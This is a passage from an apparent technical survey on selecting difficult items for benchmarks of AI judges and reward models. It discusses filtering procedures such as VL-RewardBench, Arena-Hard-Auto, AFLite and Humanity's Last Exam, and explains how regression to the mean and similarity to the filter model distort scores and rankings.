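Li and colleagues collected pairs of answers from five existing preference datasets, some about everyday questions on images and some about hallucination, meaning descriptions of things the image does not show. They used four small vision-language models, each with about 7 billion parameters, as filters. Each model judged every pair three times, with the answers in random order, and its majority verdict counted. Li and colleagues kept only the 3,785 pairs that all four models got wrong.

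People then reviewed these pairs, taking about 65 seconds on each, or about 68 hours for one pass. They removed pairs with wrong labels, pairs in which both answers were wrong or differed only in style, and pairs with unreadable images or questions that needed more than graduate-level knowledge. This left 932 pairs, a quarter of what the filter had let through. The losses are clearest for the everyday questions, where the sources supplied 7,165 candidates and the final benchmark has 183.

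The benchmark is meant to challenge large models, but Li and colleagues argue for choosing its pairs with small ones. A test built on the failures of today's best model goes out of date when the next one appears, they argue, and one model's failures may be peculiar to it. When four different small models all fail on a pair, Li and colleagues expect the cause to be more basic. To test this, they drew random pairs with the same mix of tasks. Google's two Gemini models scored above 95% on the random pairs, but the better of the two, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 67% on the benchmark, which shows that the filtered pairs were hard for much larger models too.

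Li and colleagues chose the other 318 of the benchmark's 1,250 pairs without requiring any judge to fail on them. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered reasoning questions about images, and the researchers paired answers whose lengths differed by less than 10%. GPT-4o drafted a label for each of the 1,204 candidate pairs, and people checked the labels and kept about a quarter of the pairs.

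Li and colleagues selected the perception pairs because models failed on them, but did not select the reasoning pairs this way, and the scores reflect this difference. All 16 models they tested scored above 50% on the reasoning pairs, while 15 scored below 50% on the everyday questions and 11 did so on hallucination. Li and colleagues conclude that basic perception holds these models back more than reasoning does, citing error rates above 67% for noticing and recognising objects against 42% for reasoning. But their selection would produce a gap in that direction even if the models were equally good at both. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is much stronger than the models used to filter the pairs, did better on hallucination (72.5%) than on reasoning (64.2%).

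In *Agent-RewardBench*, Men, Jin and colleagues (2025) selected less strictly for items that models fail. The benchmark tests judges that rate single steps taken by an AI agent, such as where to click on a web page or what to do next in Minecraft. Ten models proposed steps for each query, and the team dropped queries on which the proposals were all right or all wrong. They then formed ten pairs per query, each with one right and one wrong step, and had three small models judge every pair in both orders. They kept mainly the pairs of medium difficulty.

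Because pairs are compared only with others for the same query, hard queries don't displace easy ones, and the mix of topics stays roughly the same. In VL-RewardBench, by contrast, a topic that small models handle well could disappear. The within-query method measures difficulty coarsely, however. Three models each judge a pair in two orders, giving six verdicts, so a pair's accuracy can take only seven values, and ten pairs cannot all have different accuracies. Many of the choices between "medium" and "hard" must have depended on a single verdict.

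Men and colleagues report that the filter and a check by three graduate students reduced 1,443 entries to 1,136. The selection was stricter than these counts suggest. No task ended up with more items than it had queries at the start, which suggests that about one pair per query, or a tenth of the pairs, survived.

They also checked whether difficulty carries over to other judges. With the three small filter models excluded, the remaining judges were most accurate on the easy pairs and least accurate on the hard ones. The filter models' results therefore reflect something that also affects other judges, which could be task difficulty or a shared weakness.

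Men and colleagues chose pairs of medium difficulty because judges hardly differ on very easy or very hard ones. This fits the earlier calculation that a pair is most informative about a judge that gets it right 81% of the time. If small models get a pair right half the time, a stronger judge's accuracy on it may be close to 81%. If four small models all get a pair wrong, the judge's accuracy is likely to be further from 81%, unless the judge is much stronger.

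### Choosing demanding prompts

Benchmark builders can also select prompts before anyone has answered them. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024, a different team from the one behind VL-RewardBench) did this with a procedure called BenchBuilder. The resulting benchmark, Arena-Hard-Auto, uses an AI judge to rank chat models and does not test the judge itself. The selection method would work equally well for a test of judges, and it has better evidence behind it than most alternatives.

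The pool was 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Li and colleagues removed duplicates, conversations with several turns and prompts in languages other than English, and grouped the rest into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4-Turbo then gave each prompt one point for each of these qualities:

- **Specificity:** it asks for a well-defined output.
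- **Domain knowledge:** it tests knowledge of a particular field.
- **Complexity:** it has several parts or levels.
- **Problem-solving:** it requires working out a solution.
- **Creativity:** it calls for a creative approach.
- **Technical accuracy:** the answer has to be precise and correct.
- **Real-world application:** it relates to practical use.

Li and colleagues discarded prompts with fewer than six points and topics that averaged fewer than five. From the more than 500 topics that remained, they picked 250 at random and took two prompts from each. The final 500 prompts are 0.25% of the original pool. Game development and mathematical proofs scored high, while "Flirty Texting Strategies" scored low. They acknowledge that the criteria may favour technical subjects.

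GPT-4-Turbo scores each prompt without seeing any answers, and a prompt can be selected even if no model fails it. The score is therefore an estimate of difficulty. To test it, Li and colleagues sampled 50 prompts at each score and compared pairs of models whose strength was known to differ, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. The stronger model's win rate rose with the score.

The Arena-Hard-Auto paper compares benchmarks by separability, the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. Of the 190 pairs among 20 leading models, Arena-Hard-Auto separated 87.4% (166 pairs) and MT-Bench separated 22.6% (43 pairs). Some of this gap comes from size. Arena-Hard-Auto has 500 prompts and MT-Bench has 160, and that difference alone would make Arena-Hard-Auto's intervals about 1.8 times narrower. AlpacaEval, whose 800 prompts were not selected the way Arena-Hard-Auto's were, separated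 83.2%.

Li and colleagues made a fairer comparison with a second pool of prompts, from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They ran BenchBuilder on 150,000 of these prompts, selected 250, and compared them with 250 drawn at random from the same source, using GPT-4-Turbo as the judge for both sets. They measured agreement with human votes by rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking and by confidence agreement. Confidence agreement scores each pair of models 1 if both rankings clearly separate the two models in the same order, −1 if they do so in opposite orders, and 0 otherwise, then averages the scores.

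| Measure | 250 selected prompts | 250 random prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Separability | 86.7% | 75.6% |
| Confidence agreement with human votes | 88.6% | 36.4% |
| Rank correlation with human votes | 0.915 | 0.455 |

This is strong evidence for selection, because the two sets have the same size, source and judge. Selection improved separability modestly. The percentages fit a comparison of ten models, or 45 pairs, in which case selection added five pairs to the 34 that random prompts could separate. Selection improved agreement much more. Random prompts separated most of the models but often ranked them differently from human voters. With so few models, a few swaps can change the rank correlation a lot, but Li and colleagues also report that Arena-Hard-Auto clearly beat two random sets of 500 prompts from Chatbot Arena.

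The choice of judge also matters. When Li and colleagues kept the 500 prompts but replaced GPT-4-Turbo with Claude 3 Opus as the judge, confidence agreement with human votes dropped from 90.9% to 66.7%. Their headline figure of 98.6% comes from a comparison that corrects for answer length and formatting on both sides and uses only human votes on hard prompts. It therefore supports the claim that the benchmark predicts what people prefer on hard prompts, not what they prefer in general.

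The method is also cheap. Scoring 200,000 prompts cost about $500 with GPT-4-Turbo and would have cost about $45 with Llama 3 70B, which gave a similar improvement over random prompts. Li and colleagues compare this with the more than $120,000 spent on GPQA, a set of about 500 science questions written by experts. GPQA's cost also covered verified answers, which BenchBuilder doesn't provide. A test of judges needs such answers, or at least labels, so the method would save less there.

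### Choosing by estimated item statistics

If results from many models already exist, the cheapest option is to use them to select items. SMART filtering, an early example by Gupta, Ross and colleagues (2024), removes questions that are easy for leading models, that models have probably seen in training, or that closely resemble others in the set. On three multiple-choice tests, it cut the number of questions by 48% on average, and the shortened tests correlated better with Chatbot Arena's ranking than the full ones did.

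Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, estimated all four IRT parameters (discrimination, difficulty, floor and ceiling) for every item. They ran 12 language models on 41,871 items from 11 general benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K. Their method, PSN-IRT, uses one small neural network to estimate each model's ability from its identity and another to estimate each item's four parameters from the item's identity. The four-parameter formula combines these estimates to predict the model's chance of success on the item, and both networks are trained together to fit the observed results. The method does not use the item's text, and a version that did predicted results slightly less well.

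PSN-IRT correctly predicted 80% of held-out results, against 72% for the best conventional IRT fit. Zhou and colleagues also ranked the 12 models separately on each half of the test data. PSN-IRT ranked them identically on both halves, while three of the four conventional methods produced rankings with a Kendall correlation of 0.97. That difference is small, because a correlation of 0.97 means that only one of the 66 pairs of models changed places.

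A benchmark maker can then use the parameters to compute each item's Fisher information and keep the most informative items. Zhou and colleagues report that sets chosen with PSN-IRT can be smaller than the original sets and still match human rankings of models more closely, and that they separate the top models better.

Whether this approach selects hard items depends on which models the maker wants the benchmark to separate. In Zhou and colleagues' data, item difficulties rarely exceed 1, while the best models have abilities well above 3. An item with a discrimination of 2, a difficulty of 1 and no guessing provides only 7% as much information about a model of ability 3 as about a model of ability 1. A maker would therefore pick the hardest items available to rank the best models, but quite different items to rank average ones.

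The weak point is the small panel of models. Twelve right-or-wrong results can form only 4,096 different patterns, so on average about ten items share each pattern, and the data can't distinguish between them. Zhou and colleagues tested the stability of their estimates by refitting on random subsets of the items, and the new parameters correlated with the old ones at 0.74 to 0.95. But every refit used results from the same 12 models, and the split panels in Cong and colleagues' grading study showed that changing the models is a harder test of difficulty estimates.

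### What each procedure counts as hard

| Procedure | What gets an item in | Kind of "hard" |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | GPT-4o answers the question both rightly and wrongly | Question near the edge of one model's ability |
| RM-Bench | The wrong answer has a subtle error, and style varies | Small difference in content, sometimes with a misleading style |
| RewardBench 2, maths | Eight models produce at least one right and three wrong answers | Question that at least some models get wrong |
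| VL-RewardBench, filtered pairs | Four small judges all pick the wrong answer | Very low success among weak judges |
| Agent-RewardBench | Three small judges have middling success, compared with other pairs for the query | Medium difficulty for weak judges |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | The prompt has at least six of seven qualities | Request that looks demanding to an AI annotator |
| SMART filtering | Leading models do not all find the question easy, and it is neither familiar nor repetitive | Question that is not yet too easy |
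| PSN-IRT | The item has high estimated information | Difficulty suited to the models being compared |

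## Why selected items look harder than they are: regression to the mean

Most of these procedures keep an item because some model got it wrong. The item may be hard for that model, or the model may have made a chance error on that run, and a single result doesn't show which. A subset picked this way is therefore easier than it looks, and the model's scores on it rise when it is run again. This is an example of regression to the mean, in which cases picked for an extreme result on a noisy measurement tend to be less extreme on the next one.

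### One judge, two runs

Suppose a judge compares 1,000 pairs of answers. On 500 of them it has a 90% chance of picking the better answer, and on the other 500 it has a 60% chance. A benchmark maker runs the judge once and keeps the pairs it misses. On average, that leaves 50 pairs from the first group and 200 from the second.

The judge scores 0% on these 250 pairs because the set includes only pairs it got wrong. On a second, independent run, it should get 45 of the 50 and 120 of the 200 right, or 66% overall, even though neither the judge nor the pairs have changed.

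The harder group makes up 80% of the subset but only half of the pool, so the judge's expected score is 66% on the subset and 75% on the pool. The subset is therefore 9 points harder for this judge than the pool, but it looks 75 points harder in the run used for selection.

There is a general formula for this. Let $\mu$ be the judge's average chance of success across the pool and $\sigma^2$ the variance of that chance from item to item. The judge's expected score on the missed items, when it tries them again, is

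$$\mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{1-\mu}$$

In the example $\mu$ is 0.75 and $\sigma^2$ is $0.15^2$, or 0.0225, which gives 0.75 − 0.09 = 0.66. If the judge had the same chance of being right on every pair, the variance would be zero and it would score 75% again, because only luck would have determined which pairs were selected.

A judge that always gives the same verdict on the same pair is at the other extreme. Its chance of success on each pair is either 0 or 1, so the variance is as large as it can be and the formula gives zero. If this judge is right on 750 pairs, it misses the same 250 every time and stays at 0% on them however often the maker reruns it. Its benchmark score then has a lasting penalty, which is a different problem from a rebound. Swapping the order of the answers or rewording the prompt could still change some of its verdicts. Real judges fall between these extremes.

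The rebound can badly mislead readers if a results table mixes old and new runs. For example, two judges may have the same chance of getting each pair right but make independent errors. If the benchmark's maker keeps only the pairs the first judge got wrong and then tests the second judge on them, the table will show 0% for the first and 66% for the second. Rerunning the first judge on those pairs would remove the whole difference.

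Requiring more failures helps, but it uses up the pool quickly. If the maker keeps only pairs that the judge misses twice in a row, about 85 remain, and the judge scores 62% on them the next time. After three misses in a row, about 33 remain and the next score is 60%. The score can't go any lower, because the pool contains no harder pairs.

Regression to the mean especially affects two-answer items, because a judge that guesses is still right half the time. If the four small judges that filtered VL-RewardBench had all guessed independently, one pair in 16 would have passed the filter, and the same judges would have scored about 50% on those pairs the next time. But nearly all the models tested on the benchmark's everyday questions scored below 50%, which chance selection alone can't explain. Either something in the wrong answers led the models to prefer them, or some of the labels were wrong.

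### Items that only seem to discriminate

Benchmark makers can run into the same problem when they keep the items that best separate strong judges from weak ones. Suppose 20 judges of known ability answer 1,000 items, and the true correlation between ability and success is zero for every item. The measured correlations will still scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{19}$, or 0.23. The top 5% of a normal distribution averages 2.06 standard deviations above the mean, so the 50 items with the highest measured correlations will average about 0.47 by luck.

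On this panel, these 50 items would look like a nearly perfect test, because the total score correlates with ability at about 0.97. On 20 new judges, the expected correlation is zero. The panel correlation is so high because each item happens to favour the stronger judges on this panel, and the rest of the noise largely cancels when the item scores are added up.

Checking for this problem requires new judges, because rerunning the same 20 may not expose it. The chance pattern comes from which judges are on the panel, so it will recur if their answers are repeatable.

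The effect shrinks only with the square root of the number of models in the panel. With 12 models, as in the PSN-IRT study, the top 5% of useless items would have an average correlation of about 0.62 by chance alone. With the 114 models that Land and Bikel used, it would be about 0.19.

Most items in a real pool discriminate to some degree, so their measured correlations reflect both real differences between items and chance. Suppose the true correlations average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.15. With 20 judges, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.21, so only about a third of the variance in the measured correlations is real. The best guess for an item measured at 0.6 is then about 0.4, a third of the way from the average to the measured value.

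### How large the effect is in real data

The best-documented case comes from image recognition, where ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, was for years the standard test. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set, ImageNet-v2, by following the original procedure as closely as they could, and models scored 11 to 14 points lower on it. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues traced much of the drop to how Recht's team had matched the new photographs to the old ones.

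The matching used selection frequency, the share of crowd workers who agree with a photograph's label. Models do better on photographs with a high selection frequency. Recht and colleagues collected candidates from the photo site Flickr, showed each to about ten workers, and chose a set with the same distribution of selection frequencies as the original.

The ImageNet photographs had already passed a quality filter, while the Flickr pool probably held many more unclear ones. If three quarters of the workers accept a photograph from each source, the Flickr photograph is more likely to be a poorer one that was shown to generous workers, and the ImageNet photograph a better one that was shown to strict workers. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping every coin in a pile of fair coins ten times. About one in 1,024 lands heads every time, just as a coin that always lands heads would,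 but its next ten flips will almost certainly include tails.

They also built a simple model of this bias. If $n$ workers rate each photograph, a share $n/(n+\alpha+\beta)$ of the matched set has the intended selection frequencies, and the rest resembles the raw pool. Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how selection frequency varies in that pool. If both are 2, 29% of the set resembles the raw pool with ten workers per photograph, and 9% does with forty.

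To measure the real effect, Engstrom and colleagues had 40 new workers rate each photograph. Recht and colleagues had found average selection frequencies of 71% for the original set and 73% for the new one. The new ratings gave 85.2% and 80.7%, so a 2-point lead became a deficit of 4.5 points. The accuracy gap then shrank as the correction improved:

| Treatment of selection frequency | Accuracy gap |
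|---|---|
| Original matching | 11.7 points |
| Reweighting with the 40 new ratings | 5.7 points |
| The same, with a standard correction for remaining bias (the jackknife) | 4.6 points |
| A statistical model of the rating noise | 3.6 points |

The last figure has a margin of 1.5 points either way and depends on the curves Engstrom and colleagues chose to fit. They had also changed the workers' pay and screening, which could have affected the new ratings. But the bias also appears in the old ratings. When the team matched photographs using five of the original workers, those five overstated the selection frequency by 2 to 3 points compared with the workers left out. Matching with five workers instead of ten also widened the accuracy gap from 12 to 14 points.

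Here the selection favoured clear photographs, so the chosen ones were less clear than they had seemed and scores fell. Selecting for difficulty instead makes scores rise. A benchmark maker who replaces an old hard subset with new pairs of the "same" difficulty would face the same matching problem if the pairs were matched using only a few verdicts on each.

A more recent case comes from SkillsBench, which tests coding agents with and without "skills", folders of instructions that an agent can load for a task. In *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, Zhang and Long (2026) reanalysed its results in 1,421 cells, each covering one agent set-up on one task with at most three runs per condition. Agents that did well without a skill seemed to do worse with one.

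To test whether this was real, they set aside one run per condition in each of the 1,202 cells that had at least two runs per condition. They selected cells using the remaining runs, measured the results on the runs they had set aside, and averaged over 2,000 random splits.

| Reason for picking the cells | Effect of the skill, runs used for picking | Effect of the skill, held-out runs | 95% interval, held-out runs |
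|---|---|---|---|
| Score of at least 80% without the skill | −16.1 points | −0.5 points | −4.0 to +3.1 |
| Lower score with the skill | −56.2 points | −9.9 points | −16.8 to −2.7 |

The first loss nearly disappeared. The second shrank a lot but stayed clearly below zero, so those cells were not pure noise. Zhang and Long warn against treating 9.9 out of 56.2 as the real share of the loss, because the cells contain different effects and other disturbances could also make the two conditions differ.

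A skill that has no effect can easily appear harmful. An agent that passes a task 70% of the time, with or without the skill, has a 34% chance of passing all three runs without it. When that happens, the agent scores 100% without the skill, but its expected score with the skill is still 70%, so the skill appears to lower its score by 30 points.

A decision rule can appear to improve scores when it is tested on the same runs that guided its decisions. Zhang and Long tested a rule this way that loads a skill only if the agent scores below 80% without it. On those runs, the rule scored 2.9 points higher than always loading the skill. When they shuffled the "with" and "without" labels inside each cell, which removes any real effect, the apparent gain rose to 4.5 points. On held-out runs, the rule's gain was 0.1 points, with an interval that included zero.

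### How much luck a filter lets in

Two well-known tests use very different filters. Both evaluate question-answering models rather than judges, but their filters are documented in detail.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) contains 2,500 difficult questions from experts in more than a hundred subjects. Before submitting a question, contributors had to try it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and they also had to try text-only questions on o1-mini and o1-preview. A short-answer question qualified only if every model failed, while a multiple-choice question still qualified if one model got it right, to allow for lucky guesses. (The paper's main text instead says that the models had to do worse on average than random guessing on multiple-choice questions.) More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions for human review.

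For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wanted questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. In May and June 2026 they tried each candidate four times on each of five models: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. To pass, a question had to get at least one wrong answer in those 20 tries, and it had to be simple to explain, solvable without expertise, and surprising for a leading model to fail. They kept 321 questions, and the finished benchmark has 544 prompts. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, these prompts form 136 families, each with one original question and three variations.

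A third test uses a much stricter criterion, though only to describe results, not to choose items. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, reports that all eight models failed 461 of its 2,876 items on all three runs, which is 24 failures in 24 attempts at each of those items.

The table shows the chance that an item meets each criterion, assuming that every model has the same chance of success on the item and that all attempts are independent. For Humanity's Last Exam, the table uses the rule for written answers, with six models making one attempt each.

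| Chance of success per try | First Exam: at least 1 failure in 20 | Last Exam: 6 failures in 6 | HumanSightBench: 24 failures in 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 18% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 95% | 64% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | nearly 100% | 1.6% | under 0.1% |
| 20% | nearly 100% | 26% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 100% | 74% | 29% |

The First Exam's filter mostly removes questions that models almost never miss. Suppose each model got every candidate question right 99% of the time. The 18% of questions that passed would have an average error rate of 5.5% in the 20 tries used to select them and 1% in the next 20, so the first 20 tries would overstate the error rate more than fivefold.

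The Last Exam's filter admits few questions that models often get right, but retries weaken it. If each of the six models solves a question 20% of the time, there is a 26% chance that all six will fail it. If its author tried the same question three times without changing it, it would have a 60% chance of passing the filter at least once.

Real models share weaknesses, so their failures are not independent and the table is only a rough guide. Still, items that every model fails on every run are much less likely to have been selected by chance. The models may share a weakness, or the official answer may be wrong.

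### Rebound or progress?

After building Humanity's Last Exam, Phan and colleagues gave the finished set to the models they had used to filter its questions. GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. Phan and colleagues attribute these scores to randomness in the models' answers, and chose to leave the questions in instead of filtering again. They also warn that small rises near zero are weak evidence of progress.

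Some of this may not be a rebound. About 24% of the questions are multiple-choice, and the filter kept those even if one model got them right. If one model got every one of them right, the average filter model would already have scored 4 to 6% during selection. Reviewers also helped contributors revise questions after the filter had run, and the grader changed from GPT-4o to o3-mini. The rerun scores, 3 to 8 points depending on the model, are therefore a rough upper limit on the rebound.

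The limit is low because most of these questions require a written answer, which a model can rarely guess. On a set of answer pairs, accuracy could rebound to 50% after an equally strict filter, because a judge that guesses is right half the time.

Newer models score far above that limit. systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)* puts the leading scores in the mid-30s in early 2026 and Claude Fable 5 at about 53% by the middle of the year. Subtracting GPT-4o's 2.7-point rebound from that 53% leaves about 50 points. Luck in the selection can't explain that much, though some of it could come from search tools or from training on the public questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the exam among its legacy evaluations.

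Progress is much harder to measure with Humanity's First Exam. Kelly and colleagues report that the top five of 18 models get 96 to 98% of the prompts right on a single try. The questions were chosen because models failed them, but the filter would let through 46% of questions that every panel model gets right 97% of the time. The panel models could therefore score about 97% on a fresh run without any progress. Measuring progress since the questions were chosen would require comparing new models with fresh runs of the five panel models.

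The benchmark is still useful despite its loose filter. Kelly and colleagues also measure how often a model is consistently right across repeated tries and all the variations in a family. By that measure, scores for 12 representative models range from 18.6% to 92.4%, although each model succeeds at least once in 98.5% or more of the families. Many of the failures are therefore intermittent. The benchmark is meant to measure such failures, but they are also the most likely to disappear on a rerun when someone picks hard items based on a single failed run.

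### Testing for the effect

The simplest test is to rerun the filter models on the selected items, with the same prompts and settings, and compare the new score with the one from the selection run. One rerun is usually enough to detect a large rebound. On the 250 pairs in the first example, the rebound is 66 points, and the standard error of the new score is about 3 points.

The rerun also shows how much of the apparent difficulty was real for that judge. In the example, the judge scored 75% on the pool, 0% on the selected subset in the selection run, and 66% on the same subset in the rerun. The real drop was 9 points out of an apparent 75, or 12%. A rerun score of 75% would have meant the subset was no harder than the pool, and a score of 0% would have meant every failure was repeatable.

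A maker who already has several runs of each judge doesn't need new ones. With three runs, the maker can use two to choose which items to keep and the third to score the judge on those items. Averaging over different splits, as Zhang and Long did, makes the estimate steadier, but the splits reuse the same runs, so they add no new evidence.

Neither version is very informative about a judge that repeats its verdicts exactly. The maker can instead reverse the order of the answers or reword the prompt slightly, and count how many failures recur.

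If the maker selected items for their discrimination, the maker has to split the judges into two halves, choose items using one half's results, and use the other half's results to check whether those items still separate strong judges from weak ones. If the panel is too small to split, the maker can use the shuffling test instead. Shuffling each item's results among the judges removes any true link with ability, so repeating the selection on the shuffled data shows how high a correlation luck alone would produce. For 20 judges and the top 5% of items, that correlation is 0.47, as in the earlier example, and items selected from the real data must have a clearly higher one.

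## How the model used as a filter distorts the ranking

Rerunning a filter model shows how many of its errors were due to chance, but it doesn't remove the bias caused by errors that recur. Other judges make some of the same errors, and judges that resemble the filter make more of them, so they score lower on the hard subset than equally good judges that don't resemble it.

### Three equally accurate judges

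Suppose judges A, B and C each pick the better answer on 800 of 1,000 pairs, and a benchmark maker keeps the 200 pairs that A gets wrong. B's errors have a correlation of 0.6 with A's, while C's are independent of A's.

If B's errors were also independent of A's, A and B would both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of the pool. The correlation adds 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 9.6%, so they both miss 13.6%, or 136 pairs. All 136 are in the hard subset, so B gets 64 of the 200 right and scores 32%. C misses a fifth of the hard subset, just as it does in the rest of the pool, so it still scores 80%.

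For a judge with the same accuracy $s$ as the filter, the score on the filter's misses is

$$s(1-\rho)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. C's lead of 48 points over B therefore reflects only how much each judge resembles A. If both had the same correlation with A, they would lose the same number of points and stay level.

A judge's similarity to the filter model, A, can affect its rank more than a large difference in accuracy. A judge that scores 90% on the pool, but whose errors correlate with A's at 0.6, scores 54% on the items A gets wrong, while an independent judge that scores 70% on the pool also scores 70% on those items.

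A correlation of 0.6 is realistic. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, three leading judges from different companies, on 400 pairs from RewardBench 2. Their accuracy was 91 to 93%, and their errors correlated at 0.56 on average. Five small open judges averaged 66% accuracy. Their errors correlated at 0.20 with each other but at only 0.07 with those of the leading judges. The table shows the scores these averages imply if a benchmark maker keeps only the pairs that one judge misses.

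| Filter | Other leading judges | Other small judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 66% |
| A leading judge | 40% | 55% |
| A small judge | 89% | 53% |

If a leading judge were the filter, the small judges would outrank the other leading judges despite being 26 points less accurate on the pool.

Wrong labels could account for some of the correlation between leading judges' errors. If 5% of the labels were wrong and the judges otherwise made independent errors on 3% of pairs, they would score about 92% and their errors would correlate at about 0.59. Differences in difficulty between pairs seem a less likely explanation, because the average correlation among six leading judges stayed at about 0.47 after the researchers adjusted for how hard the small judges found each pair.

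### How AFLite works

The most thorough study of filter models used AFLite. The algorithm first appeared in *WinoGrande* (2019), a large set of commonsense puzzles, and is meant to remove items that a model can solve through accidental patterns, such as a word that usually goes with one label. It works in five steps:

1. Fine-tune a language model on a small part of the data. Use it to turn every other item into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the item.
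2. Split those items at random into two parts. Train a simple classifier on one part to predict labels from embeddings, and have it predict the labels of the other part. Repeat this with many random splits.
3. Give each item a predictability score, which is the share of these predictions that were right.
4. Remove the items with the highest scores, up to a fixed number, provided that their scores reach a threshold such as 75%.
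5. Go back to step 2 with the remaining items. Stop when too few items reach the threshold or the set has shrunk to a chosen minimum size.

The classifiers are weak, but they work from the language model's embeddings, so the language model acts as the filter. It takes more compute to run than the classifiers but has to process each item only once. For WinoGrande, the researchers fine-tuned the model RoBERTa on 6,000 of their 53,000 items and then discarded those 6,000.

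In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) used AFLite to build three filtered versions of SNLI, one each with RoBERTa, the somewhat weaker BERT, and an older model called ESIM. Each SNLI item has two sentences, and a model must decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither.

| Filter | RoBERTa's accuracy | BERT's accuracy | RoBERTa's lead |
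|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 91.3% | 1.3 points |
| ESIM | 78.9% | 74.7% | 4.2 points |
| BERT | 71.4% | 61.8% | 9.6 points |
| RoBERTa | 62.6% | 57.0% | 5.6 points |

RoBERTa leads every time, but its lead is largest when BERT is the filter. These figures don't isolate the effect of filtering the test set, though. Le Bras and colleagues also filtered the training data, so the examples the models learned from differed from row to row.

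### Eighteen filters and four datasets

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, changed AFLite so that it filtered only the evaluation data. They ran the usual procedure on the training items, but in each round they also had the same classifiers predict the labels of the evaluation items, and removed every evaluation item that reached the threshold. The classifiers never trained on the evaluation items. The models under test learned from the ordinary training set, so only the test changed from one filter to the next.

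Phang and colleagues used each of 18 pretrained models as both a filter and a test-taker. The models ranged from a tiny version of BERT trained on little text to DeBERTa models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, which were among the best of their day but are small now. The four datasets were SNLI and MNLI, which share a format, and Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, which contain multiple-choice questions that require common sense. They averaged their results over three training runs and three filtering runs.

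Stronger filters generally produced harder tests. Most models scored between 80 and 90% on the full MNLI set, but after filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing. Scores on SNLI fell similarly, while on the two commonsense sets most models stayed well above chance. But the weakest models did slightly better on three of the four datasets as the filter got stronger, which fits the calculation for small and leading judges.

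The ranking of the 18 models changed with the filter. On MNLI and SNLI, strong filters scrambled it badly. On the commonsense datasets, the better models still tended to rank higher, but their exact order varied.

Phang and colleagues also examined cases where the filter and the tested model came from the same pretrained model. No model rose in the ranking, and all but the weakest, which had no room to fall, dropped several places. This differs from the rebound on a second run because the filter and the tested model were separately trained copies, so the errors they shared came from their common origin or from similar training.

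The filters also tended to select items on which people disagreed. Each evaluation item in MNLI and SNLI has labels from five annotators, at least three of whom had to agree for the item to enter the dataset. The table shows the average agreement.

| Items | MNLI | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Full evaluation set | 88.5% | 88.1% |
| Left by the weakest filter | 87.2% | 85.8% |
| Left by the strongest filter | 73.2% | 73.2% |
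| Removed in the first round by the strongest filter | 90.6% | 89.6% |

Three votes out of five is 60% agreement and four is 80%. Agreement on the items left after filtering averages 73.2%, so at least a third of them had two dissenting annotators. In the full MNLI set, at most 29% of items did. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these items were hard, ambiguous or mislabelled. Whatever the cause, a model's rank on the filtered test depends heavily on how often its answers match those of a narrow majority.

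Le Bras and colleagues earlier found a similar decline on SNLI. Human accuracy, measured with the same kind of annotator labels, fell from 88.1% on the full set to 77.8% after filtering with RoBERTa.

### A biased test or a noisy one?

Phang and colleagues offer two interpretations of the unstable rankings. Filtering may make a test unreliable for comparing models, or a strong filter may leave items on which every model performs close to chance, so that small random differences determine the order. A perfect filter would leave only items on which no model could beat chance, and the ranking would then be random even if the filter favoured no model.

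Sampling noise explains much of the change in ranking on MNLI and SNLI. With the strongest filters, all 18 models scored between 35 and 45%. If 1,000 items remained, each score would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, while models spread evenly over that range would be only 0.6 points apart. Many neighbouring models would therefore change places on a new sample of items.

Noise alone can't explain the penalty for models that share a base with the filter. Noise can lower the best models in the ranking, since they can't rise any higher, but it should also raise models from the lower half. Phang and colleagues found no model that rose when its own base was the filter. The ranking also changed on the commonsense sets, where scores were far from chance. Noise and bias probably both affected the ranking, and a larger hard subset would reduce only the noise.

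### A judge benchmark filtered with ChatGPT

These experiments tested classifiers, but a similar pattern appears in LLMBar, the source of the neighbouring-prompt pairs on which Starling did badly. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, built it in two parts. For the "natural" part, they took 100 pairs from existing preference data, editing them where needed so that one answer was clearly better. For the "adversarial" part, they looked for wrong answers that seemed polished. They had ChatGPT judge each candidate pair eight times, using four prompts and both answer orders. They dropped the pair if most of the verdicts were right, and checked the remaining pairs by hand.

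| Judge, simplest prompt | Natural | Adversarial | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93.5% | 73.1% | 20.4 points |
| PaLM 2 | 82.0% | 60.7% | 21.3 points |
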